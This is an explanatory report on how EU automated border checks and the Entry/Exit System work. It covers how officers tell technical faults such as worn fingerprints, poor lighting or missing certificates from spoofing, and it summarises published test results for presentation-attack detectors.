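# Human oversight of automated border checks and telling technical faults from spoofing

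## How an automated border check works and what the officer does

Automated border control uses machines to check whether a passport is genuine, whether the person carrying it is its owner, and whether that person may cross the border. A border officer would otherwise make these checks by hand. The two main types of machine are e-gates and self-service kiosks. An e-gate is a barrier that reads a passport, compares the traveller with it and opens if all checks pass. A kiosk records a traveller's passport data, face and fingerprints before the traveller meets an officer or walks on to a gate. Officers supervise both types and handle any case that the machine does not clear, which is called an exception.

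Suppose a woman from outside the EU arrives for a short holiday and stops at a kiosk of the kind that French airports and Channel ports installed for the autumn of 2025, according to The Connexion's *French air and ferry ports brace for new Entry/Exit System rules*. The kiosk reads her passport and photographs her face, but it rejects her fingerprints twice and directs her to an officer. The officer has to decide why the scans failed, and the possible causes can look much alike. The sensor may have broken down, which would be a technical fault, meaning an unintended failure of a sensor, software, network, document chip or stored record. Her skin may be too dry or worn. Or she may be attempting deception, which means trying to pass as someone else or to avoid recognition. In this case it would be spoofing, which is deception that targets the sensor, for example with a fake fingerprint.

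The kiosk supplies data to the Entry/Exit System (EES), the EU database that records short-stay visitors from outside the EU and replaces the stamp in their passports. The database holds each visitor's fingerprints, facial image, and the date and place of each entry and exit, from which the authorities calculate how long the visitor may still stay (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024, *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*). According to FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, the system started on 12 October 2025 with a six-month phase in which not all functions were in use. FRA cites a Commission estimate of about 300 million recorded crossings a year. EUAA, the EU's asylum agency, reports that the system was operating at every external border crossing point by April 2026. The database does not record EU citizens, though they may use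 the same e-gates.

### From the passport reader to the gate

At an e-gate, the traveller first lays the open passport face down on a reader. *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), which the EU border agency Frontex produced with experts from national border forces, describes the stages that follow, as does its technical companion (Frontex, 2015). The order of the stages varies between installations, and some run at the same time.

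The reader photographs the data page in visible, infrared and ultraviolet light and extracts the lines of letters and digits at the bottom of the page. Software checks that these lines are consistent and that the page looks as it should under each light. The lines also give the traveller's nationality and date of birth, which determine whether the traveller may use the gate. If the reader cannot read the lines, the automated check ends and an officer takes over.

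The gate then reads the chip inside the passport, which holds the owner's photograph and, in EU passports since 2009, two fingerprints. The issuing state signs this data digitally. To test the signature, the gate computes a digest (a short numerical summary) of each block of data it has read and compares it with the signed digest on the chip. It then traces the signature, through a certificate, back to the issuing country's root certificate. The border authority must keep a copy of that root certificate in a trusted store. The reader and chip also exchange data to test whether anyone has substituted the chip. Frontex treats this electronic check as the primary one because it establishes that the photograph on the chip is the one the issuing state put there.

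If a certificate is missing, the gate cannot complete the signature test. Frontex requires the system to record this outcome as "Failed", as it would for an altered chip, so a "Failed" result does not by itself show that the chip was altered.

The camera then takes a series of frames. Software finds the face in each one, crops it, rotates it so the eyes are level and selects a good image. In systems that use fingerprints, a sensor and its software do the equivalent for fingers. The comparison software converts the live image and the stored image into templates, which are compact numerical descriptions, and computes a similarity score. This one-to-one comparison is called biometric verification. If the score is above the match threshold, the machine treats the two samples as coming from the same person. Otherwise, it captures another image and tries again until it finds a match or runs out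 of time. A refusal at an e-gate may therefore be the result of several failed comparisons in a row.

A high score shows only that two samples are alike. The spoof detector, which makes errors of its own, uses either a dedicated sensor or image-analysis software to check whether the live sample comes from a live, undisguised person. Standards call this presentation attack detection. In 2015 Frontex recommended but did not require such a detector, and suggested video surveillance for the operator as a supplement.

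The system also searches databases, such as those of lost and stolen passports or people wanted by the police. A hit sends the traveller to an officer, however good the biometric match is. Fixed rules then combine the results, and the gate opens if every required check has passed and otherwise stays shut.

### Enrolment and later verification

The woman at the kiosk has not reached this point because she has not crossed the border since the EES began. The database has nothing to compare her with, so she is enrolling. A European Commission presentation to national officials, the Council of the European Union's *Entry/Exit System Automated border control systems* (2025), explains how first and later crossings differ. On a first crossing, travellers may enter their data at a kiosk or in a mobile app, but the system records the data only once a border guard has verified them. On later crossings,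 the machine verifies one or two biometric identifiers, the traveller may go through an e-gate, and a border guard monitors the results.

EuroAirport's *How does automation ease border crossings for non EU nationals* tells passengers that the kiosk has already sent the officer in the lane its data, the results of checks against other databases, a confirmation of identity and the number of days the visitor may still stay. The officer can then ask further questions.

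The possible reasons for a refusal depend on whether the traveller is a first-time or returning visitor. A first-time visitor has no EES file, so a mismatch with stored fingerprints cannot be the cause. The kiosk probably could not obtain a usable image, or a spoof detector raised an alarm. A returning visitor may also be refused because her prints do not resemble the ones on record.

A mistake at enrolment also does lasting harm. Frontex noted that passport gates depend on the quality and accuracy of the data in the travel document, and the same must hold for a database record. If the officer accepts smudged prints because a queue is building up, every later check will compare good fingerprints with a bad reference, and an honest visitor will be refused at one border after another until someone replaces the record. If the officer enrols a person who is carrying someone else's passport, later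 checks will confirm the wrong identity each time, because the live face and fingerprints will match those on file. The passport's real owner will fail to match if he is later checked against that record.

### The match threshold and its two errors

No threshold separates every genuine traveller from everyone else, because two photographs of one person taken years apart can differ a good deal, and two strangers can look alike. The machine can therefore fail to match a genuine traveller, which is called a false rejection, or match the wrong person, which is called a false acceptance.

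For faces, Frontex recommends a setting at which the machine accepts at most 0.1 per cent of impostors and rejects at most 5 per cent of genuine travellers. For fingerprints, the limits are 0.1 and 3 per cent. These are design targets, not measurements from working gates. The table gives an example with 1,000 genuine travellers and 1,000 impostors, who each present someone else's passport. The middle row applies the limits for faces; the scale of scores and the other two rows are invented.

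| Match threshold (score out of 100) | Genuine travellers refused, of 1,000 | Wrong persons accepted, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 50 | 1 |
| 70 | 150 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 spares 40 honest people a delay but admits nine more impostors. Raising it to 70 stops the last impostor but delays another 100 honest people. Better cameras or software can reduce both errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. At the 5 per cent limit, a row of gates that handles 10,000 genuine travellers a day would refuse 500 of them.

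The false rejection rate normally excludes travellers from whom the sensor gets no usable sample. Frontex expected fingerprint sensors to fail in this way for fewer than 3 per cent of people, because of disabilities or very weak prints. If capture failures and false rejections were each 3 per cent, nearly six in every hundred honest travellers would be sent to an officer.

The false acceptance rate has a more serious omission. It normally covers only impostors who present their own face or finger and make no effort to deceive the system. The measuring procedure that Frontex recommends has the same limitation. The system compares each live face with the stored photographs from the last ten passports and counts how often strangers match. Measuring a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 30,000 such comparisons, of which about 30 would be false matches. This is a sensible way to find out how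 often strangers resemble one another, but it does not measure how often spoofing succeeds.

### Who watches the gates

Frontex rules out "cold lines", which are e-gates that run unsupervised, and divides the work among an operator, assisting personnel and second-line officers.

The operator is the officer who supervises several e-gates from a monitoring station, watching the travellers directly or through cameras. The screen must show the overall result of each face comparison. Frontex recommends placing the live image and the image from the chip beside the result, with further details on request. Fingerprint images need to appear only when the operator requests them. The operator also watches the queue for suspicious behaviour, decides about exceptions and alerts colleagues. The operator may not leave the station while the gates are active, except in an emergency.

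The assisting personnel therefore handle anything at the gate that calls for a conversation or a closer look. They are also border guards, and Frontex distinguishes them from the airport staff who show passengers how to use the gates. They help travellers who are stuck, hold short interviews to find out whether someone needs closer examination, and escort those who do to the second-line check, a longer examination of the traveller or document away from the main queue.

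The operator's discretion depends on what has failed, and is greatest after a failed biometric verification. Frontex directs travellers with an unreadable chip, a database hit or a suspect data page to the second line. A traveller who moves too much or looks the wrong way gets advice first, and goes to an ordinary manual check if the advice does not help. When biometric verification fails, the operator decides what to do. Some systems allow the operator to accept the traveller immediately; otherwise a colleague checks the traveller's identity by hand, with a second-line check if necessary.

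These guidelines replaced an edition of August 2012. Frontex wrote them for EU citizens with electronic passports, ten years before the EES began, and issued separate guidance on travellers from other countries in the same year. It is unclear whether a newer edition has replaced them; Frontex tells anyone who cites them to contact its research unit for the latest version. More recent guidance covers the EES itself. FRA's *Entry/Exit System* (2025), which draws on fieldwork at ten crossing points in six countries, advises first-line officers on informing travellers, processing personal data, supporting people with specific needs and treating those who have overstayed. None of its four headings covers telling a technical fault from fraud. In September 2025 the Commission was also drafting practical guidance on the phased start, including derogations and the suspension of the system, according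 to its presentation to the Council of the European Union.

### The two tasks of human oversight

Human oversight is supervision by a person who can understand, question and overrule the machine's result. At a border, the officer lets through honest people whom the machine wrongly refused and catches impostors whom it wrongly accepted.

The operator can tell when the first task needs doing, because the gate stays shut, a notice appears on the screen and the traveller is left waiting. A wrong acceptance triggers no alert. The gate opens and the traveller walks on, so the operator can rely only on the two pictures on the screen and anything that looked odd in the queue. An officer in a lane behind a kiosk is better placed, because every traveller comes to the desk, including those whose data the kiosk accepted.

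It is also unclear whether the officer will do better than the machine. In 2015 Frontex said that officers' performance at comparing faces was unknown, which prevented a full comparison between e-gates and manual checks.

The two tasks can conflict in a single case. An officer who overrules a refusal corrects the machine's error if the traveller is honest, but makes a false acceptance if she is not. For the woman at the kiosk, the officer's approval also creates her record, so the decision affects more than one crossing. If dry skin caused the refusal, sending her to the second line delays her and may embarrass her. If spoofing caused it and the officer approves her anyway, the EES stores a false identity that later checks will confirm.

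## Signals that can mean either a fault or deception

When a machine refers a case to an officer, the officer sees only a symptom, such as a failed fingerprint scan, a face score below the threshold, or a passport chip that did not respond. These symptoms can have innocent or deceptive causes.

The University of Reading's *Spotting the Impostor* distinguishes two kinds of people who try to deceive a biometric system. An impostor wants the machine to take him for someone else, while a concealer wants to avoid recognition, for example because he is on a watchlist. A failed comparison stops the impostor, at least for the moment, but it may be what the concealer wanted. At the monitoring station, that failure can look like the result of a broken sensor or a poor photograph. Europol's 2025 survey of known forms of spoofing, *Biometric vulnerabilities*, notes that evaluators tend to consider only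 impostors, although concealers matter just as much to the police.

### No usable fingerprint

Fingerprint software finds the points where a skin ridge ends or splits in two, and compares their positions and directions with those in a stored print. Many systems first score the image's quality, and a traveller whose score is too low has to try again. In 2015 eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the border databases, used such scores when it tested equipment for the future EES, as its *Smart Borders Pilot Project* (2015) describes. If the system cannot capture and extract the data at all, eu-LISA calls this a failure to acquire.

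Older travellers have had failures to acquire at EES kiosks. The Connexion's *Older Britons struggle with EES due to faded fingerprints* describes a 72-year-old woman travelling from London to Rome in late May 2026 who tried five times to register her fingerprints, then joined a long queue for an officer. The Leader published similar accounts in August 2026. Angela Evans, 80, tried several kiosks at Palma de Mallorca with help from airport staff, but none could register her prints. Ian Gardner and his wife waited about 20 minutes for the kiosks at Naples, which rejected them both, and then stood for two hours in a queue served by a single officer.

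A passenger called Barbara had the same trouble at Salzburg on arrival and again on departure. According to Antena 3's *Probleme la granițele UE*, a Romanian report that credits The Telegraph with her account, she said that several terminals seemed unable to record fingerprints, including hers, and that she later found out she no longer had any. There may have been two innocent causes at once, faulty scanners and worn skin. Cleaning the scanner would not have helped her, even if the scanner was the reason other passengers had trouble.

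Travellers who contact a newspaper have usually had a bad experience, so these accounts do not show how often kiosks fail. Better evidence on age comes from a 2019 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which The Connexion summarises. The researchers analysed more than 400,000 fingerprint samples from people aged 0 to 98 and found that image quality declines gradually from about age 65. But they measured image quality, and refusals also depend on the minimum quality a kiosk's software accepts. A small decline would turn away many 70-year-olds if most of them score just above that minimum, but few if most score well above it.

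An average over all ages can also hide a high failure rate among older travellers. Suppose, as an invented example, that one traveller in ten is over 75, and that the scanner fails for 20 per cent of this group and 1 per cent of everyone else. The overall failure rate is then 2.9 per cent, under the 3 per cent ceiling that Frontex expected, even though one in five travellers over 75 needs an officer. A border authority therefore needs failure rates by age as well as a total.

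Fingerprint scans can also fail for innocent reasons other than age. Manual work wears down the ridges, and dry skin, skin conditions, scars and some forms of chemotherapy can spoil a print. Sometimes the finger is just in the wrong position. When an 80-year-old woman went to collect her French passport, the town hall's scanner rejected her prints until an official held her arthritic finger straight. The Connexion points out that EU law exempts people who physically cannot give fingerprints, but the Commission has not specified a single procedure for handling them when a kiosk fails.

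The equipment can also be at fault. The Leader mentions dirty or greasy scanner screens. In the 2015 trial, which involved about 58,000 volunteers at 18 crossing points in 12 countries, eu-LISA attributed success rates below 30 per cent mainly to set-up and technical constraints. Extreme temperatures and direct ultraviolet light on the lens sometimes caused problems outdoors. An officer who sees many failures at one kiosk therefore has reason to suspect the equipment rather than the travellers.

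Deliberate damage to the skin destroys the same ridge details as age and manual work do, so someone who has altered their fingerprints to hide their identity may produce much the same poor image as a retired bricklayer. Europol says that accidental damage is typically less severe and less extensive than deliberate damage, but that in some cases the two are difficult to tell apart.

Europol also describes a series of cases from 2009 in which people under deportation orders tried to get back into Japan. Some women wore plastic film that imitated another person's fingerprints, and others had their own fingerprints surgically altered. They wanted to keep the border system from matching them to their own records. Europol relies on news reports for these cases and does not explain how the women were caught. If a scanner had obtained no print from such a traveller, the officer would have seen an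 ordinary failure to acquire.

The missing print also makes it harder to find an earlier record that the traveller may have registered under another name. eu-LISA concluded in 2015 that a face alone could not identify a person in a very large database. That conclusion was about the technology of the time, but it explains why an officer cannot treat a missing fingerprint as unimportant.

### A low face match

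E-gate cameras depend on the light in the building, and in the 2015 trial eu-LISA found lighting to be the main environmental constraint on the gates. A bright window behind the traveller or a dim hall leaves the face dark, so the software has less detail to compare. On moving trains, conditions changed while the camera was working. Elsewhere, verification accuracy reached 93 per cent. If that figure is the share of volunteers whom the software matched to their own passports, it failed to match 7 per cent, slightly more than the 5 per cent that Frontex allows.

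A traveller's height and pose also affect face verification. Which?'s *Border chaos* reports that a tall man at Split Airport in Croatia had to squat so that the machine could take his picture. A camera that adjusts to the traveller's height partly solves this problem, and in the 2015 trial, kiosks with automatic adjustment often verified faces better than the manual booths did.

Honest travellers also behave oddly at e-gates. Paul and Kühne (2023), in *I Don't Know if It Wanted Me to Dance*, observed 57 test runs with e-gates in a German laboratory and interviewed participants. Some did not know whether to look straight ahead or down. Others moved back and forth in front of the display to find the right place to stand, and one participant compared this to dancing. People who had gone through several times found the process easy and called it intuitive, although they had learned it by trial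 and error. An operator watching for suspicious behaviour will therefore see plenty of hesitation and shuffling from travellers who are simply new to the gate.

A tilted head, glasses and heavy make-up can all hinder recognition. The University of Reading lists examples of each as ways people may conceal their identity, but all three are also very common in airports. The Leader notes that identical twins may also cause confusion.

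A man may carry the genuine passport of someone who looks like him. The passport passes the document checks because the state issued it and signed the photograph. If the owner has not reported it lost or stolen, a search of the database of lost and stolen passports finds nothing. Only the face comparison can then stop him. If the comparison fails, the operator sees a valid passport and a score below the match threshold, the same result that an honest traveller produces in front of a bright window.

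A morphed photograph, which blends two faces so that both people may match it, is harder still to notice. Europol says that applicants in several countries supply their own passport photographs, so a morph can end up in a genuine passport. The chip's signature is valid because the issuing state put the picture there. If the gate refuses the traveller, the officer sees a photograph that resembles the person only roughly, as many old passport photographs do. Even trained examiners miss many morphs. Europol thinks a number of these passports have circulated in recent years, but it has no count.

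### A spoof alarm

A spoof alarm, like a low score, can be ambiguous. Although the detector exists only to find spoofing, it measures physical properties and cannot measure the traveller's intentions. Dedicated sensors measure signs of life or how skin reflects light, as Europol explains, while image-analysis software looks for traces that an artefact may leave. In both cases, an alarm means that the sample did not look enough like the live, undisguised skin the designers expected.

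A fake fingerprint, a mask, a printed picture or a screen can set off a spoofing detector, but so can a real finger or face. The University of Reading explains that the international testing standard includes a separate error rate for genuine samples that a detector rejects. These false alarms probably share some causes with failed fingerprint scans and low face-match scores. Bad light, a smeared sensor, very dry skin, a plaster on a fingertip and heavy make-up all change what the sensor records, and any of them could plausibly trigger an alarm in one detector and not in another.

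The standard defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the sensor with the goal of interfering with the system's operation. Whether make-up counts as an attack therefore depends on why the traveller is wearing it. The officer has to judge that intent, and the alarm is at most a reason to look for evidence of a goal to interfere.

It is unclear how often officers at real borders face such attacks. Europol cautions that most vulnerabilities known to researchers are still confined to laboratory tests, and that closely regulated law enforcement systems may be far less susceptible than cheap commercial ones. An operator who sees an alarm at an e-gate could therefore be facing a real mask for the first time or yet another error.

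### An unreadable chip

Passport chips can fail because people bend passports, drop them in water or carry them in back pockets for ten years. Someone may also damage a chip on purpose, because a traveller whose chip doesn't work goes to a manual check, where the officer has to rely on the printed page. In *When digital identity fails*, Magnasco lists normal wear, accidental damage and deliberate damage as the three explanations an officer has to consider, and argues that it is often difficult or impossible to choose between them.

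Magnasco is marketing director at Linxens Government, which sells identity technology, so he has a commercial interest in better ways of examining chips. His article contains no failure rates. Good figures are scarce, he writes, because relatively few organisations systematically record the state of the chip when they discover document fraud. Without those records, nobody can work out what share of dead chips belongs to fraudulent travellers, or even whether dead chips are more common among them than among honest ones.

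The reader or the traveller may also be the cause. Paul and Kühne report that participants in the German laboratory used a card with a chip in place of a passport, and some were unsure which side should face up or whether the card had to lie straight. Sometimes the gate cannot handle a whole class of documents. According to Emerging Europe's *Border line*, e-gates in France still could not read British or American passports months after the EES began. A fault on that scale is easy to recognise because it affects every traveller with such a passport, but the officer has no comparable clue when a single chip does not respond.

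### A failed certificate check

The test of the chip's signature can break down at two points, and they support different conclusions.

If the digest that the gate computes does not match the signed digest, the data on the chip have changed since they were signed. This is serious because a forger may have replaced the photograph or the name. If the digests match but the gate cannot trace the signature to a trusted root certificate, it cannot confirm who signed the data. A forger may have written and signed the chip, or the border authority may lack the country's certificate. In the second case, an honest traveller with a genuine passport will have the same problem at every gate that uses the same certificate store.

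The system records both faults and deception as "Failed", so an officer has a better chance of telling them apart if the screen also shows which step failed. A run of failures among passports from one country would suggest a missing certificate.

Signature tests check the passport but do not identify the person carrying it. The rightful holder may present a passport with a missing certificate, and an impostor can pass every signature test with a stolen one.

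### A conflicting or missing record

When a returning visitor gets an error at the e-gate, the cause may be the visitor's existing file in the EES. A reader of The Connexion who had crossed the border several times under the new system repeatedly received an error message at the e-gate. On his latest journey, a border guard showed him the file, and he learned that it contained no print of his right little finger. He has an old injury to that finger and thinks this may be the reason.

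Service interruptions can leave larger gaps. Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* reports that Lisbon, Porto and Faro airports stopped collecting biometric data because of waiting times on the morning of 11 April 2026, one day after the EES became fully operational, and resumed that afternoon. The EU had allowed countries to suspend parts of the system when necessary for 90 days after the launch, with a possible 60-day extension. According to Emerging Europe, the system has also crashed repeatedly at many airports, notably Lisbon and Gran Canaria, and officers have gone back to stamping passports by hand.

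The problem continued into the summer. Authorities reported that they had to switch the system off when travellers overwhelmed it, which left passengers without biometric registration (Macdonald, 2026, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*).

A visitor who crossed during such an interruption may later have no fingerprints on file, or an entry without an exit. If the exit never reached the database, someone who left on time could look like an overstayer. eu-LISA foresaw this in 2015 and recommended that border posts store data locally while the central system was unavailable and send them afterwards, and that authorities develop manual procedures for correcting missing entries and exits. The accuracy of a travel record depends on whether officers and local systems carried out those steps.

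Deception can produce the same signals. A traveller without an entry record may have avoided the border check. A traveller whose fingerprints are already on file under another name may have used two identities, though a change of name or an officer's mistake could also lead to two files. False records can also be created at kiosks. After the 2015 trial, eu-LISA concluded that kiosks need human supervision, mainly to prevent unauthorised people from being enrolled.

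A conflict in the records can cast suspicion on the wrong person. If an impostor has enrolled with a woman's passport, the woman herself fails to match when she travels. The officer is then dealing with an honest traveller, and the deception that caused the mismatch happened at another border, perhaps months before.

### The signals side by side

The table brings these causes together. It does not give probabilities, which depend on the equipment, the travellers and the time of day.

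| What the officer sees | Innocent causes | Deceptive causes |
|---|---|---|
| No usable fingerprint | Worn, dry or scarred skin; age; illness or medical treatment; a stiff finger; a dirty or badly installed scanner | Altered fingerprints |
| Low face match | Backlight or dim light; pose or height; glasses or make-up; an old photograph | Another person's genuine passport; a morphed photograph; a mask or other disguise |
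| Spoof alarm | An error by the detector, to which poor light, unusual skin, make-up or a dirty sensor may contribute | A fake fingerprint, a mask, a printed picture or a screen |
| Unreadable chip | Wear; accidental damage; a badly placed passport; a gate that cannot handle the document | A deliberately damaged chip |
| Failed certificate check | No copy of the issuing country's certificate in the trusted store | Altered data or a forged chip |
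| Conflicting or missing record | Incomplete enrolment; an outage or suspension; a change of name or an officer's mistake; earlier misuse of the traveller's passport by someone else | A second identity; enrolment with another person's passport; an entry that avoided the border check |

Several rows can apply to one traveller. An elderly man with an old passport may have worn fingerprints, an old photograph and a damaged chip, all for innocent reasons related to age. Three failed checks count as separate evidence of deception only if their innocent causes are unrelated.

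### Deception that causes no exception

All these signals come from checks that did not go smoothly, so an impostor whom the machine accepts produces none of them. A person on a watchlist who successfully conceals his identity also produces none, because the search reports no match, which is the normal result for someone who is not on the list.

A fall in exceptions can mean that more spoofing attempts are succeeding. Europol cites research in which face recognition systems accepted up to 57 per cent of attempts with custom-made silicone masks. Real borders have officers and may have spoof detectors, so the figure does not carry over to them. But if it did, 100 attempts would lead to 43 exceptions and 57 ordinary crossings, and the border authority would know only about the 43. If better masks then raised the success rate to 80 per cent, exceptions would fall to 20 and the gates would seem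 safer to the operator.

The best-known mask case came to light because someone outside the border check happened to look at the whole person. In 2010 a young man wearing a realistic silicone mask of an elderly white man got past border security in Hong Kong and boarded a flight to Canada. According to news reports recounted by Europol, a flight attendant noticed that his hands and arms looked young but his face looked remarkably old. An e-gate that crops the camera image to the face would have removed the hands and arms, and an operator who looked only at the two portraits on the screen could not have made the comparison.

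Official statistics have the same gap. In the first six months of the EES, authorities recorded 66 million crossings and refused entry to 32,000 people, about one per 2,000 crossings, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66m border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*. Almost 7,000 of those people had overstayed, and officials considered nearly 800 a threat to internal security. The Commission presented the system as a success in stopping criminals, impostors and document fraudsters. By the summer of 2026, the totals had grown to about 108 million travellers and 44,000 refusals, mostly because of missing or invalid documents or visa problems, according to Gulf News' *Holiday havoc*.

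These numbers show that officers do stop people, but not the base rate, which is the share of all travellers who attempt deception. Most refusals do not involve a false identity, and impostors who get through are counted among the millions of ordinary crossings. A rise in detected impostors could mean that more people tried, that the checks improved, or both.

Switching off biometric capture reduces the number of recorded exceptions even further. Queues shrink because the kiosk no longer rejects worn fingerprints, such as those of an 80-year-old. But it can't reject fake fingerprints either, so the officer loses signals that could have pointed to deception.

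Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks* explains that police forces have no unified system for reporting attacks on biometric systems and use different codes for the types of attack, so even the attempts that officers notice do not give a reliable picture. Europol therefore recommends using a common coding scheme and collecting data internationally on real attacks. Until such data exist, an operator who catches no impostors in a year cannot tell whether nobody tried or everyone who tried got through.

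## How spoof detectors decide and how often their alarms are false

A spoof detector converts sensor data into a score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how often the detector flags honest travellers, how often it misses fakes, and how rare real attempts are.

### From sensor data to an alarm

Spoof detectors use several kinds of physical evidence, alone or together. Software that works with an ordinary camera mostly analyses texture, because paper, screens and moulded materials do not reproduce the fine detail of skin exactly. Depth sensors measure the relief of a face, which a flat picture lacks. Infrared sensors measure how a surface reflects infrared light, which skin reflects differently from many other materials. Some hardware detects properties of living skin, such as its temperature or the blood vessels beneath it.

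Detectors can also check for movement, such as whether the eyes blink on camera. *A-Live* (2026) describes a detector that uses ordinary phone sensors to look for tiny muscle movements. Its developers report 9 misses in 61,000 spoofing trials on Android phones and 13 false alarms in 3,000 trials with real users. These figures do not apply to a border, because they concern people holding phones and because a traveller wearing a mask at an e-gate is still a live person.

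Testers also separate active detectors from passive ones. An active detector prompts the person to do something, such as turn their head, and analyzes the response. A passive detector works from the images alone.

Developers train most current detectors on samples from real people and known fakes. The software adjusts its calculations until the real samples tend to score high and the fakes low. In LivDet, an international competition for fingerprint detectors, each image gets a score from 0 to 100, and the organisers count anything below 50 as an attack. With that threshold, a smear on the glass could lower a finger's score from 51 to 49 and set off an alarm. An operator who sees the alarm without the score cannot tell a borderline case from an extreme one.

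### The two error rates

The international testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines a separate rate for each kind of mistake:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = attacks that the detector classes as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = genuine samples that the detector classes as attacks ÷ all genuine samples

APCER is the share of fakes that the detector misses, and BPCER is its false-alarm rate. Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of artefact because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, if a test contains equal numbers of printed photographs and masks, a detector that stops every photograph and misses every mask has an average APCER of 50 per cent.

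Neither rate concerns the match itself: an honest traveller can match her passport perfectly and still set off the spoof detector.

The limit involves the same trade-off as the match threshold. The scores of genuine and fake samples overlap, so raising the limit catches more fakes but also flags more real people. Ortega del Campo, Conde and colleagues measured this on border equipment at Madrid-Barajas airport in December 2016 (*Face Recognition-based Presentation Attack Detection in a Two-step Segregated Automated Border Control*). Travellers in this pilot would enrol at a kiosk and then pass through a separate gate. The testers used genuine passports and presented either the owner's face or one of six kinds of artefact, including printed photographs, masks and screens. The detector estimated how likely each sample was to be genuine.

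| Limit | Kiosk: attacks missed | Kiosk: false alarms | Gate: attacks missed | Gate: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 76% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| 70 | 33% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| 80 | 17% | 7% | 59% | 0% |
| 90 | 11% | 73% | 45% | 0% |
| 95 | 2% | 100% | 21% | 14% |

With a limit of 95, the kiosk missed almost no attacks but flagged every genuine traveller, so an officer would have had to check them all. With the same limit, the gate flagged about one genuine traveller in seven and missed a fifth of the attacks. A border authority therefore cannot copy a setting from one machine to another and expect the same result.

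Ortega del Campo and colleagues recommended limits of 80 for the kiosk and 95 for the gate because these gave the lowest average of the two error rates. They also argued that security should count for more than convenience, since an officer can correct a false alarm. But a plain average weights both errors equally. It also doesn't account for how many people each error affects. Honest travellers vastly outnumber impostors, so one percentage point of false alarms affects far more people than one percentage point of missed attacks.

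The samples were small because the tests took place at a working border. The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, but the kiosk's 7 per cent corresponds to one false alarm in about 15 genuine presentations. The gate had 18 genuine presentations, and even if none of them set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 per cent. The airport had not yet switched on the detector for passengers. The pilot illustrates the trade-off well but provides little evidence about the error rates of present-day equipment.

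### Larger tests of face detectors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later ran a much larger test. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on archived photographs and videos, and assessed impostors and concealers separately. All the algorithms were passive and software-only. NIST did not test depth sensors, near-infrared light or systems that interact with the person, so the results provide little evidence about how well an e-gate with dedicated sensors would perform.

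Accuracy varied widely between algorithms and types of attack. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well, but for some other types every algorithm had high error rates. Even in the test with realistic silicone masks, only three algorithms kept false alarms below 5 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD, face biometric ID verification*. Ngan and colleagues note that all the artefacts were publicly known, so developers could have prepared for them. An unfamiliar artefact might fool the same algorithms more often.

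A morph detector examines the passport picture instead of the live sample, but it can also miss an attack or raise a false alarm. NIST's continuing test, *FATE MORPH*, whose accuracy summary dates from January 2026, compares how many morphed photographs each algorithm misses when it wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of genuine ones. At that setting, a row of gates that handles 10,000 honest travellers a day would produce 30 false morph alarms. Detection is improving, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, which reports on a workshop where NIST presented its results.

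The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete products for checking identity remotely, where people typically photograph themselves with a phone. An earlier round covered 21 systems, and four stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed 2 per cent of the attacks with screens and printouts, but one missed 88 per cent. Error rates also varied with the model of phone. However, Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that one of the two passive systems with no misses failed the usability requirement on all three phones in the test.

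DHS ran the next round in 2025, with human participants and minimum standards for both error rates. It tested six active and 12 passive detectors. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive detectors met the standard for false alarms, but only one met the standard for catching attacks. Two of the active detectors met the standard for false alarms, and three met the standard for catching attacks.

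| Detector in the 2025 DHS test | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| An active system DHS did not name | 0% | about 6% |

The Idemia transactions took 23 seconds on average, while the Paravision software ran in 2.3 seconds. This gives a border authority that wants short queues a reason to prefer passive detectors, although most of those tested missed too many attacks.

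A detector's good result against one class of attack is also weak evidence of how well it handles the others. Aware reported that its passive detector blocked every attack in class C, one of the three classes in the test, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. But Paravision's was the only passive detector to meet the overall standard for attacks, so Aware's must have missed too many attacks in the other classes.

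### Fingerprint detectors, new fakes and unfamiliar scanners

The LivDet competition has tested fingerprint detectors since 2009. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) points out that attackers refine their techniques from year to year. A good score from an old round may therefore no longer hold.

In the latest round, the organisers supplied no training data, so each team had to choose its own. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for three detectors on two optical scanners, with 1,750 genuine images from each. Some fakes were made by traditional methods and others by a newer one. The table shows one of the competition's challenges.

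| Detector and scanner | False alarms | Traditional fakes missed | Newer fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP, Dermalog scanner | 13.3% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| UNIFESP, Green Bit scanner | 2.2% | 15.4% | 28.1% |
| Dermalog, Dermalog scanner | 1.8% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| Dermalog, Green Bit scanner | 0.9% | 3.3% | 57.5% |
| JIIOV, Dermalog scanner | 0.9% | 7.1% | 46.2% |
| JIIOV, Green Bit scanner | 1.8% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

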